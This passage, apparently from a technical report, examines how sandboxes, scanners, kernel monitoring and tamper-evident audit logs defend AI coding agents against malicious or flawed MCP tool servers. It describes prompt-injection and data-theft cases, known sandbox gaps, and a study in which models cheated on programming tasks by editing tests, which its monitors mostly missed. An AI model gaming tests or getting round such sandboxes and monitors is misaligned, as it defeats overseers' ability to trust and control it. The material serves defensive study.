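Restricting what a tool's process can reach requires less attention than approval prompts or code review. A rule that denies the process all network access blocks hidden uploads in the current version of the tool and in every later one. It works even if the user reads nothing and the model follows hostile instructions.

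Such a rule can also take effect before the first tool call. If the host had launched the fake cryptocurrency servers in a sandbox that allowed connections only to the exchange, their background process could not have fetched its encrypted file from anywhere else. However, a sandbox applied at launch does not cover installation. A developer who installs a package in an ordinary terminal runs its installation script with full permissions, which is how `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` opened its first reverse shell.

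The rules can block only access the tool doesn't need. An email server has to reach the email service, and `postmark-mcp` sent its blind copies through that same connection.

### How a sandbox blocks an action

A program can calculate freely in its own memory, but for almost everything else it has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system. These requests are called system calls. Suppose a local weather server contains hidden code that reads the user's private SSH key and sends it to a stranger. In a sandbox, the attempt would go as follows:

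1. Before the server's code runs, a launcher sets the rules. The process may read its own program files and contact one weather service.
2. The hidden code makes a system call to open the key file.
3. The kernel finds no rule that permits this and returns an error instead of the file.
4. The code tries to contact the stranger's address, and the sandbox refuses that too.

Any program the server starts inherits the same limits, so the hidden code can't avoid them by starting a helper. Sandboxes use several mechanisms to enforce such rules, often in combination:

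| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock (Linux) | Files, folders and network ports | Distinguish one website from another |
| seccomp (Linux) | Types of system call | Distinguish one file from another |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files and network access, under a profile | Run on other systems |
| Container | The files, processes and network that a program can access | Protect against flaws in the kernel, which it shares with the host |
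| WebAssembly runtime | Everything the user hasn't explicitly granted | Run most existing servers unchanged |
| Network proxy | Which addresses a program can contact | Stop programs that connect directly |

*Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for agents' code that combines the two Linux mechanisms, Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces Landlock's fixed rules, such as which folders a process may write to, without relying on another program. But Landlock can restrict network connections only by port, and nearly all secure websites use the same one. Sandlock therefore uses seccomp to pass each connection attempt to a supervisor program, which checks the address against a list.

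*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) explains that a seccomp filter checks which system call a program is making and sometimes the call's simpler arguments. A process can tighten its filter later but never loosen it. Most production software starts with a permissive filter and rarely tightens it, partly because developers don't know exactly which system calls their software makes.

A container gives a program its own view of the computer. A virtual machine isolates the program more strongly because it has its own kernel. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every tool server in one or the other. The server's files should be read-only except in chosen folders, and it should be able to contact only approved addresses. It should also not inherit passwords or environment variables, which are settings a program receives at startup and often include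 secret keys.

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. These programs run inside another program, called a runtime, which gives them access to files and other resources through a standard interface called WASI. A program cannot access a folder unless the runtime has opened that folder for it.

A network proxy receives a program's outgoing requests and forwards only those to approved addresses. The sandbox has to block direct connections so the program can't bypass the proxy. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the requested hostname but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a program sends to an approved site.

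GitHub's proxy can also protect credentials, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. The server receives a placeholder instead of the real access token, and the proxy swaps in the token when the server contacts an approved address. If a malicious server sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it.

Limits on file and network access depend on each other. As Anthropic points out, a process with unrestricted network access can send away any secret it can read. A process with unrestricted file access can easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

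### Which hosts restrict tool servers

Many coding hosts have a sandbox, but it often covers only the commands that the model runs in a terminal. A local tool server is a separate process, so the host has to sandbox it too. In the second half of 2026, the documentation for four hosts, including VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* and OpenAI's *Permissions*, described the following arrangements on the user's own computer:

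| Host | Can its sandbox cover local tool servers? | Does it do so by default? |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes, one server at a time, on macOS and Linux | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (the command-line version) | Yes | Only after the user turns the sandbox on |
| Claude Code | Only if the user runs all of Claude Code inside a separate sandbox | No |
| Codex | The documentation describes limits on commands only | No |

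In VS Code, the user lists the folders a server may write to and the web domains it may contact. For reading, the user can only list files to block. VS Code's example blocks the folder that holds SSH keys, but the server can still read any other sensitive folder the user forgets to list.

VS Code also stops asking the user to approve tool calls to a sandboxed server. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* presents this as an advantage for browser tools, which would otherwise need approval at every step. But a sandbox can't check whether a call matches the user's request. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, the model sent the chat history through a legitimate server that needed its connection to WhatsApp. Sandboxing that server in VS Code would have removed the approval prompt without blocking the message.

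On 2 June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of Copilot's local sandbox, which limits shell commands. The command-line version can now also sandbox tool servers. By default, sandboxed programs can read the settings of developer tools, including stored tokens for package registries, and can connect to any public address. If these rules apply to servers as they do to commands, a malicious server could still steal these tokens. The user can prevent this by turning off access to developer tools or by allowing connections only to listed addresses.

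Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, local tool servers run with the user's full access. To restrict them, the user can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is still in beta. Anthropic says the runtime can also wrap a single tool server.

*Update README.md (#2564)*, a change to Codex's documentation, explained that calls to trusted MCP tools intentionally ran outside the sandbox because users had configured and trusted those tools, and because the tools often had to contact outside services. The need for outside access is a real difficulty, but the argument from user trust would have applied to `postmark-mcp` too. Later OpenAI documentation covers MCP calls under its approval rules.

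Other products have similar gaps. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes limits on commands, and the sandbox in the code editor Zed restricts only the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages. Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that local servers run on the user's computer, outside the isolation that Docker Sandboxes provides. A user who turns on a sandbox therefore can't assume that it covers tool servers.

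### Using a sandbox to find hidden effects

A sandbox that logs blocked actions also helps reviewers see what a tool tries to do. If a unit converter tries to open a password file, the log will show the attempt even though it failed. Reviewers can provoke such attempts by planting fake secrets and running the server.

Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, built a scanner on this principle, which they call SandScope. It works in four steps:

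1. It plants canaries, which are unique fake values, in the server's environment variables and in a file. It also puts separate canaries in the arguments of tool calls.
2. It starts the server. Programs available as WebAssembly run under WASI, with access only to a chosen folder and chosen variables. Other servers run normally, and the researchers advise placing untrusted ones in a container or similar sandbox.
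3. It calls tools that appear harmless. If a tool needs a file path, for example, the scanner supplies the path of the planted file.
4. It searches the results for canaries, including copies in simple encodings, and separately records signs of network activity, such as connections that the sandbox denied.

In its first test, on 30 programs with known behaviour, SandScope found 16 of the 18 that should have triggered an alarm and raised no false alarms on the other 12. Both missed programs imitated malware that contacts its operator, and nothing in their output revealed the connection. Users are least able to see hidden connections like these, so the overall score understates the importance of the two misses.

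The researchers then selected 100 popular repositories related to MCP, of which 91 were suitable for testing. SandScope completed a basic scan of only 35. Of the others, 31 failed to start properly, 19 could not be built, and six failed during a call or timed out. A deeper scan of the 35 worked for 33 and found canaries in the results from 12.

In one repository, a tool returned a planted environment variable, so a real secret in its place would have reached the model. In another, an error message only repeated a value that the scanner had put in the call, so the 12 findings cannot all be counted as confirmed vulnerabilities.

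For hidden side effects, the network results are more useful. The researchers compared what each server's tools declared with signs of network activity during the scan:

| Network use | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Declared and observed | 5 |
| Declared but not observed | 14 |
| Observed but not declared | 4 |
| Neither | 10 |

Four of the nine repositories with observed network activity had not declared it. In one, a desktop settings tool tried to contact an outside browser-support address, and the monitor recorded the denied connections. The program that classified the declarations may have misclassified some of the four. The sample is also small and covers only servers that started without much configuration.

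A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. SandScope avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest they write or delete files, and these are among the tools most likely to have harmful side effects. It would also miss encrypted data and might never trigger a delayed change like the one in Deadbugz.

Other scanners watch the process more closely. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes running servers in a container and monitoring them with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs observe activity inside the kernel. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports running ten real MCP servers in a container and logging their outgoing web requests. Unlike a list of denied connections, such a log includes requests to permitted services.

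### MCP-FSD: testing tools against an inferred scope

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues, who had studied the flaws in Anthropic's Git server, used a sandbox to detect vulnerable tools and to test a remedy. Their system, MCP-FSD, looks for filesystem capability laundering, in which an attacker can make a tool reach files beyond those its description and settings justify.

To demonstrate it, they look for an argument *a*\* and a file *f*\* that meet three conditions:

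- The tool *t* reads *f*\* when it receives *a*\*.
- Permission to read *f*\* is not in *B*(*t*; *d*).
- The contents of *f*\* appear word for word in the tool's response.

The researchers started with a large collection of servers and narrowed it down:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings from nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers they tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers triaged | 4,806 |
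| Triaged servers flagged for unexpected file access | 787 |
| Confirmed vulnerable cases | 150 |

The 787 flagged servers (16.4% of those triaged) appeared able to work with files even though MCP-FSD had not classified them as file servers. This is only a rough warning sign, because a server that gives an agent memory may have good reason to save files.

The 150 cases came from a separate examination of source code, which flagged 2,818 servers, and are not a subset of the 787 that survived further testing. Each case is a tool paired with a scope rather than a whole server. Dividing 150 by 787 or 4,806 would therefore not give the share of vulnerable servers.

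#### Inferring the scope of `git_add`

To infer each tool's scope, MCP-FSD first has a language model draft one from the command that launches the server and the tool's input fields and description. It then adds any files that the source code shows the tool needs to run.

The `git_add` tool is allowed to read and write anything in the project folder, because staging a file updates Git's records there. It can read, but not change, the libraries and system files that the server needs. MCP-FSD puts an ordinary file inside the project folder and a fake credential outside both areas.

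#### Three runs

MCP-FSD then runs the tool three times. A case counts as confirmed only if all three runs have the required result:

| Run | Required result | Result for `git_add` |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without a sandbox | The response contains the fake credential | Staging the file and requesting a diff returned the credential |
| Normal use in the sandbox | The tool works and the sandbox blocks nothing | Git staged the ordinary file and returned its diff |
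| Attack in the sandbox | The response does not contain the credential | The operating system denied access to the file |

The first run checks that the flaw is real, the second checks that the tool is still usable under the restriction, and the third checks that the restriction stops the attack. The runs used nono, a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS.

In 136 of the 150 cases, the researchers confirmed the result by searching the responses for the fake credential. For the other 14, they relied on different evidence, such as a file that the tool had written. Most of the attacks were simple, with a plain file path being enough in 144 cases. The other six required a specially prepared document.

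In 38 cases, the attack got past a path check in the server's code. Anthropic's reference server for file access had similar flaws in 2025. One check compared only the beginning of a folder's path, so permission for a folder called `notes` would also have covered `notes-private`. Another flaw involved symbolic links, shortcuts that can lead outside the permitted folder. Huang and colleagues recommend resolving a path to its true location before checking it. An operating-system rule is a useful second barrier because it applies to the file the process actually tries to open.

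### Why the 150 cases are not a success rate

Huang and colleagues conclude from the three runs that process isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries without disrupting benign tool functionality". The results show that isolation can do this for 150 combinations of tool and scope, but not how often it works, because only cases that passed the second and third runs were counted.

The researchers don't report how many tools leaked the credential in the first run but failed a later one, so the sandbox's success rate can't be calculated. The 150 confirmed cases would represent a 94% success rate if 160 tools had leaked the credential and ten had then failed, but only 25% if 600 had leaked it and 450 had then failed.

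The second run is also a fairly easy test of usability. It shows that the tool can perform one normal operation, staging a file, but the tool may still fail at others the user needs.

The inferred scopes may also have been wrong. MCP-FSD may count legitimate access as a vulnerability if a scope is too narrow, or miss a real vulnerability if it is too wide. The researchers checked the two parts of the system that classify tools and code against about 300 hand-labelled examples each, and more than 95% of the alarms were correct in both, but these checks did not test how well MCP-FSD inferred scopes. The Git server is a favourable example because its boundary is fairly clear.

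The study also focused on reading files and did not systematically test whether tools could create, change or delete them without authorisation, although these are central examples of hidden side effects. In one smaller test, the researchers used a server called `mcp-architect` to write a file outside its storage folder, and the sandbox blocked the same attempt. This is encouraging, but it is a single case. The definition doesn't cover network connections, so the study can't show whether a sandbox would stop a tool from uploading data.

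The researchers assumed that attackers could influence a tool's arguments but not its code, so their evidence concerns flawed servers more than malicious ones. The kernel enforces the same rules for both, but the author of a malicious server can also try to escape the sandbox.

### Broken tools and set-up work

Strict rules can stop a tool from doing its job. GitHub warns that network limits can interfere with installing packages, contacting online services and previewing websites. If the user removes the default access to the working folder, even basic Git commands fail. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, runs local MCP servers in a sandbox but requires open internet access for them. According to its documentation, this exposes the environment to data theft. The sandbox can still limit which files the servers access, but not where they send the data.

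Sandbox setup varies by system. On macOS, Claude Code can use Seatbelt without extra software. On Linux, the user must install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile that lets the sandbox start. To run all of Claude Code in Anthropic's runtime, the user must grant access to the project folder, Claude Code's own settings, temporary files and several web addresses. GitHub's sandbox requires particular updates of Windows 11.

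Containers also complicate setup. Zhang and colleagues had to map the paths of programs, settings and working folders so that their ten servers could find the right files. They still had to set up real online services and data for the servers to use.

Speed is probably a smaller problem. Rossi and colleagues report that SysComb, their system for changing a program's permitted system calls as it runs, slows software about as much as seccomp does. They warn that sending each decision to a separate supervisor program often causes significant delays. They did not measure tool servers, but these often spend much of their time waiting for the model or a website, so a small delay in each system call is unlikely to matter.

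When a restriction causes problems, the user may remove it. GitHub's sandbox lets the model request permission to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the user can turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session from the same prompt. Claude Code has a similar retry option. These options make the sandbox more practical but bring back the weaknesses of approval prompts. An organisation can disable the bypass in both products, but some commands will then be unusable.

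A sandbox may also fail to start. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without one, though the user can set it to exit instead. Sandlock won't run if the Linux kernel doesn't support the protections it needs, and the GitHub Copilot app won't run shell commands if the computer can't enforce the requested rules. This is less convenient but safer, because the user doesn't rely on protection that isn't there.

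### Flaws in sandboxes

Sandboxes are software too, and some have had flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describe several problems and what to do about them:

| Problem | Fix or precaution |
|---|---|
| A project's settings in Claude Code could override the user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox | Anthropic corrected this in version 2.1.285 |
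| On Linux, Anthropic's runtime lists the files it must protect at launch, so it doesn't cover repositories created later | Review what the agent created after an unattended session |
| A web address can pass Codex's check and then lead to a different computer | Add network controls at a lower level, such as a firewall |
| Flaws in containers, virtual machines or the kernel can let a program escape | Install updates promptly and use several layers of protection |
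| A server that can control Docker can start a new container with access to the whole disk | Never give a tool server this control |

The first problem was a bug that an update fixed. The second and third are known limitations, so a user who installs every update still has to take the precautions. The last is a configuration mistake that can undo the isolation of an otherwise sound container.

An agent can also cause harm outside a sandbox without escaping from it. Zed's documentation warns that an agent may add a malicious script to the project's build instructions. The sandbox doesn't block the change because the agent is allowed to edit those instructions. When the user later builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the user's full permissions. The sandbox can't prevent this without also blocking the agent's work, so the user has to review the agent's changes before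 running the project.

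## The case for recording what tools do and comparing it with what was asked

Neither an approval prompt nor a sandbox would have stopped the blind copies that `postmark-mcp` sent. Supporters of recording argue that some hidden effects will get past every barrier, so people need an independent record to find these effects, measure the damage and establish who was responsible.

Without such a record, Koi could only estimate how many emails were stolen. A company that had logged every outgoing email with all its recipients could have counted how many of its own emails were stolen.

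`postmark-mcp` ran for eight days before Koi's report. A company that compared its log with what users had asked for could have caught the first copied email and prevented the rest, although a log can't recover an email that has already been stolen.

### Three records of the same call

An audit log is a lasting record of calls and their effects, kept so that people can review and trace them. It can draw on three sources:

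| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol transcript | The calls, arguments and results that pass between client and server | Everything the server's code does in between |
| Operating-system events | Files opened and written, programs started and connections made on the user's computer | The reason for an event, the contents of encrypted traffic, and anything on a remote operator's machine |
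| Outbound network traffic | The addresses contacted, the amount of data sent and, if a proxy decrypts it, the contents | Changes to local files |

Each record would have exposed a different one of the earlier cases. The transcript showed the wrong phone number for the redirected WhatsApp message. The weather tool's usage history would appear only among the system events, as a write to a file. The blind copy would appear only in decrypted network traffic.

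Most monitoring products cover one or two of these. Tools such as MCP-Scan watch the traffic between MCP clients and servers (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *MCPGuard*). Logging services such as LangSmith record prompts and the tool calls a framework reports, but not what happens outside the framework (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *AgentLoupe*). Falco, a system monitor, records system events but not the user's request, which travels to the model in encrypted form. Zhang and colleagues built an interceptor that records the parameters and authorisation steps of each web request a server makes.

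A company that keeps several records has to match them. The July 2026 version of MCP standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier with each request, so one trace can follow a call from the host through the server to any service the server contacts (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This works well for honest servers, but a malicious server can hide a connection by leaving the identifier off, so the company also needs evidence that the server doesn't control.

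### How eBPF records system events

On Linux, that evidence can come from eBPF, the feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, explains how it works:

1. An administrator loads a monitoring program. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't.
2. The program attaches to a hook, which is a point in the kernel's code such as the one where a process opens a file.
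3. Whenever a process reaches that point, the program runs and can note the process number, the time and details such as the file's path.
4. It passes these details to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which can write them to a log.

Some hooks run before an operation completes, so a program attached there can also block the operation. Others only allow it to observe.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to monitor coding agents. It follows the agent's process and every process it starts, and discards other events inside the kernel. It also captures the text exchanged with the model, just before encryption or just after decryption. In one test, a web page led the agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, condensed them to 37 and passed those to a second model, which detected the attack.

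AgentLoupe, the newer system by Bao and colleagues, also tracks which files and connections an agent has touched. Both teams measured how much longer Claude Code took to complete three tasks:

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and describing a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
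| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

These delays are small enough for everyday use, but the measurements are imprecise because each figure comes from only three or five runs and the model's response time varies. Neither team measured a tool server handling many calls at once, when the slowdown might be greater.

### One call, matched and subtracted

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise `report.txt`, a file of 40 kilobytes. The model calls a tool named `summarise_file` with that path, and a local server returns a summary two seconds later. According to its description, the tool works entirely on the user's computer. Its scope therefore covers reading the file named in the call and the server's own program files. The monitor records these events:

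| Time after the call | Process | Event | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 4120, the server | Reads `report.txt` | Permitted, because the call named it |
| 0.03 s | 4120, the server | Reads one of its program files | Permitted, because the server needs it to run |
| 0.30 s | 977, a backup program | Reads `report.txt` | Excluded, because the process is unrelated |
| 0.90 s | 4120, the server | Writes `8f2.json` in another folder | Unexplained |
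| 1.10 s | 4188, started by 4120 | Connects to 203.0.113.7 | Unexplained |
| 9.00 s | 4120, the server | Reads `notes.txt` | Excluded, because it came after the result |

A reviewer, or a program, can work through the list as follows:

1. **Match by process.** Keep events from the server and any process it started. This removes the backup program.
2. **Match by time.** Keep events between the request and the result. This removes the read of `notes.txt`, which a later call had requested.
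3. **Subtract the permitted effects.** If *E* is the set of matched events and *P* is the set of permitted ones, the remainder is everything in *E* but not in *P*. Here it contains the write and the connection.
4. **Interpret the remainder.** Find out what the server wrote and sent, and why.

The fourth step is the hardest. The file might be a cache that saves the summary so the tool needn't produce it twice, and the reviewer could probably find out by opening it. The connection could have carried a usage report or a copy of the user's document. If the process sent 41 kilobytes, it probably sent a copy, whereas 300 bytes couldn't hold the whole document but could include a password. The event log doesn't contain what the process sent, so the reviewer would need decrypted network traffic to be sure.

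### Caches, telemetry and simultaneous calls

A monitor that raised an alarm for every unexplained event would soon annoy its users, because many legitimate programs keep caches or send telemetry (automatic reports of usage and errors). An administrator can check these effects once and then permit them, but a broad exception is risky. If the summariser may write anything to its cache folder and contact its developer's server, a malicious update can use both to steal documents.

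*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) studies a related problem, malicious code hidden in downloaded machine-learning models. Loading one model can cause thousands of system calls, most of them from the surrounding software. In an earlier study that traced system calls without separating these from the model's own, 84% of the flagged models were false alarms.

ModelShield marks the current thread (a sequence of work within a process) before each operation. Every system call from that thread carries the mark, and new threads and processes inherit it. ModelShield raised no false alarms on an independent set of models. Applying this to tool servers would be harder, because the server's author supplies the software that would have to set the mark, and a malicious author could attach it to the wrong call.

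Simultaneous calls can cause wrong attribution even when the server isn't malicious. If the summariser had been working on `report.txt` and `notes.txt` at the same time, the connection's process and time would have matched both calls, and there would be no way to tell which one caused it. A host could avoid this by sending one call at a time or starting a separate server process for each, though either would be slower.

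AgentSight adds a third test, which searches later system events for file names, web addresses or commands from the model's output. This would link the read of `report.txt` to the right call, but the test is weakest for undeclared effects. It wouldn't help with the unexplained write or connection, because the model never mentioned `8f2.json` or the address.

Matching can fail completely when an effect is delayed. AgentSight looks for effects within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's output. Bao and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later starts the script, and the script gives the attacker control of the machine. By then the agent may have stopped running, and the script's process isn't descended from the agent's.

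AgentLoupe handles this by labelling the file. When the agent writes the script, the kernel monitor stores a label that identifies which exchange with the model led to it. Any process that later opens or runs the script inherits the label. In a test of this attack, AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. It did the same for a poisoned instruction file that one session wrote and another followed. But these are two case studies, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated activity.

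A reviewer can often assess an undeclared effect without working out which call caused it, by checking whether any call to the server would justify it. For example, if no call to the summariser justifies contacting 203.0.113.7, the connection is suspicious.

### Covert calls leave no remainder

Subtracting permitted effects doesn't expose a covert call. In Unit 42's experiment, the log would contain a call to `writeFile` with a path, followed by a write to that path. The tool is meant to write files, so no effects would be left to flag after the subtraction.

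*AgentKernel* (2026) likewise points out that, at the level of system calls, a file write is identical whether it follows from sound reasoning or poisoned data. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for agents, had to allow for this when confirming that its attacks worked. It confirmed attacks in code mostly from system calls, but relied on a language model's judgment for attacks made of instructions.

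The log therefore has to link each tool call to the user's request, so that a reviewer can judge, for example, whether a request for a summary justifies writing a file. Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's Auto-review compare an action with the request before the action runs. Two newer systems use recorded effects to help make this comparison.

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to give a reason for every tool call. For shell commands, the model must also choose one of seven types, such as collecting information or making a lasting change. The system then compares the declared type with the files that changed. If a command declared as read-only altered a file, the declaration and the result contradict each other.

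They tested this on programming tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Two models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The automatic check found a contradiction in only three of these, partly because most of the cheating used file-editing tools, which have a fixed type. The models' stated reasons revealed the cheating in 44 runs, including those three, but human raters were needed to recognise this.

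So the 90% success rate depends mostly on models that openly explained what they were doing. A malicious server can give a model a false explanation, such as a "compliance check", and the model may repeat it as true. Bobadilla and colleagues also do not report a false-alarm rate for the 351 runs without cheating.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which limits agents on supercomputers according to their task rather than the model's explanation. A user can write the limits, choose a template or have a language model infer them from the task. The limits cover which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. AEGIS checks them against eBPF events and can slow, suspend or end an agent's job if it breaks them.

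In tests, these limits alone caught 75% of the attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%, with no false alarms on the harmless workflows tested. The researchers chose the four classes of attack themselves, and known patterns are less likely to help against new attacks. Limits on tools would catch Unit 42's file write if the task was only to summarise. They would miss the redirected WhatsApp message unless they also listed the permitted recipients.

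Other detectors only look for hostile instructions in tool results and don't compare calls with requests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured their false alarms on harmless results from two agent benchmarks. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of results, which would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, although it flagged only about 1% of ordinary emails. Horizon-Labs' detector flagged none of the AgentDojo results. Across all the detectors, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to over 90%. A low rate doesn't show that a detector works, since one that never raises an alarm also scores 0%, but a rate as high as ProtectAI v2's would make a log nearly useless.

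### What an entry should contain

Each entry should let a reviewer repeat the comparison later. For the summariser, it could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Summarise report.txt" | Judging whether the user asked for the call |
| Call identifier and times | Call 381, from 10:00:00 to 10:00:02 | Matching the call to system events |
| Server, version and fingerprints | Version 2.1, with the hashes of its code and tool description | Detecting a change after approval |
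| Tool and full arguments | `summarise_file` and the file's path | Spotting a wrong file or recipient |
| Approval | Saved approval for this server | Finding out who allowed the call, and how specifically |
| Result | Success, with the summary | Checking what the server reported |
| Observed effects | Two permitted reads, one write, one connection | Finding undeclared effects |
| Source of each part | The host or the kernel monitor | Deciding how far to trust it |

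Proposed formats cover only some of this. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a level of trust, but the draft expired in September. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines another draft standard, whose minimum fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would not show that the WhatsApp message had been redirected.

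Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented law firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway recorded a delivery. But the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. If its records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the permission records have been lost. That is a fault in record-keeping, but Zhao concludes that nobody can decide whether the firm broke its rule.

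The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply and still lack the records it needs to settle one.

### Why the server must not write the log

A malicious server that writes its own log can leave out its hidden actions. `postmark-mcp` left the extra address out of its log messages. Even if the server doesn't write the log, a local server outside a sandbox could delete or edit a log in the user's folders, so the log should belong to a separate account or be on another machine.

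MCP's own Logging feature never met this requirement. It lets a server send the client messages with a severity level, from "debug" to "emergency", and any data the server chooses. The maintainers deprecated it on the same timetable as sampling, mainly because standard logging tools already do the job, according to Van Gent. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) recommends that local servers write to their standard error stream, a separate text output, and that servers needing structured records use OpenTelemetry, a common monitoring standard.

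This changes little for audits, because the messages were the server's own account of what it did, as is anything it writes to the alternatives. A host that saved the messages as its audit log now has to build a better one, which it should have done anyway. Developers lose a convenient way to show a server's errors in the host, and nothing in the protocol replaces it, according to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python library. An honest server's messages can still help a reviewer interpret actions that go beyond the request, for example by mentioning that the server saved a cache file.

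The host's records of a server's calls are more reliable than the server's own, but they can also be wrong. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One framework, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

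The proposed remedy is to supplement the ordinary record with a second one, or ledger, which the agent's software can't write to. The ledger covers the traffic between that software and the model, the processes started and the files changed. A program then compares the two records. Entries found only in the ledger were omitted from the ordinary record, and entries found only in the ordinary record were invented or altered.

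Comparing the record of what a tool did with what was asked, using rules fixed in advance, found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set of runs, the most reliable model found only 49% of alterations by reading the record alone, and human readers found 37%.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison to calculate a "hidden call rate" from calls that appear in an independent log but not in the agent's own account. This rate would not include a covert call that the agent recorded normally.

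### How hash chains expose tampering

Someone may still try to alter the log later. A hash chain makes this visible by including the previous entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next. If H is the function that produces a fingerprint, the first three are:

1. *h*₁ = H(fixed starting value, entry 1)
2. *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)
3. *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

If an attacker removes the connection to 203.0.113.7 from entry 2, the entry no longer matches *h*₂. If the attacker also replaces *h*₂, *h*₃ no longer matches.

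An attacker with full access to the log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards. One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain with five kinds of tampering, including editing, deleting and reordering entries, and detected all 500 attempts. This result is mathematically expected if the attacker doesn't know the key, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The test didn't cover removing the newest entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

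Regularly sending the log's latest fingerprint to an outside party makes it possible to detect if someone rewrites or shortens the log, because the log will no longer match that fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that its log needs such an outside copy to expose a complete rewrite by a privileged user.

A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries, but they may have been false or incomplete when they were written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a coding agent's software omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The software's own hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, while the separate ledger exposed every omission and invented sentence.

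### What the log reveals about the user

A log detailed enough to expose a stolen email also contains private information. The Model Context Protocol forbids credentials and personal information in its log messages, which is sensible for messages that developers may read. But an audit log that omits email recipients couldn't reveal that a tool had blind-copied someone. Systems like AgentSight collect more private information, since they capture the user's whole conversation with the model.

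A company can store fingerprints in place of sensitive values. A reviewer who has the original document can then confirm that it matches, and nobody else can read it from the log. This works poorly for short or predictable values, because anyone with a list of likely email addresses can calculate their fingerprints and compare them with the log. Fingerprints also make an unfamiliar recipient harder to notice. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check a stated rule, and limiting who can read them and for how long.

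The log in *aiAuthZ* can delete old sensitive data without breaking its hash chain, where a deletion would normally register as tampering. It encrypts the sensitive contents and calculates the chain from their fingerprints. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the rest of the entry, so the chain remains valid.

After that, a reviewer can still see that a call took place and whether the system allowed it, but not what it contained. The retention period therefore has to be longer than hidden effects usually take to be discovered. Eight days would have been just long enough for the first emails that `postmark-mcp` copied, but other hidden effects may go unnoticed for much longer.

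## The dispute over who sets a tool's permissions and how finely

Both a sandbox and a reviewer checking a tool's logs need a list of what the tool is allowed to do. Most tool servers have no such list. People who agree that tools need limits disagree about who should write them and whether a limit should apply to a whole server, one tool or a single call.

### The choices in a permission model

Three research systems differ in who sets permissions and how finely. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts each server as a whole. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the user grant permissions for groups of related operations on online accounts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every call and its arguments against rules that a language model writes for the task.

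| Choice | AgentBound | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
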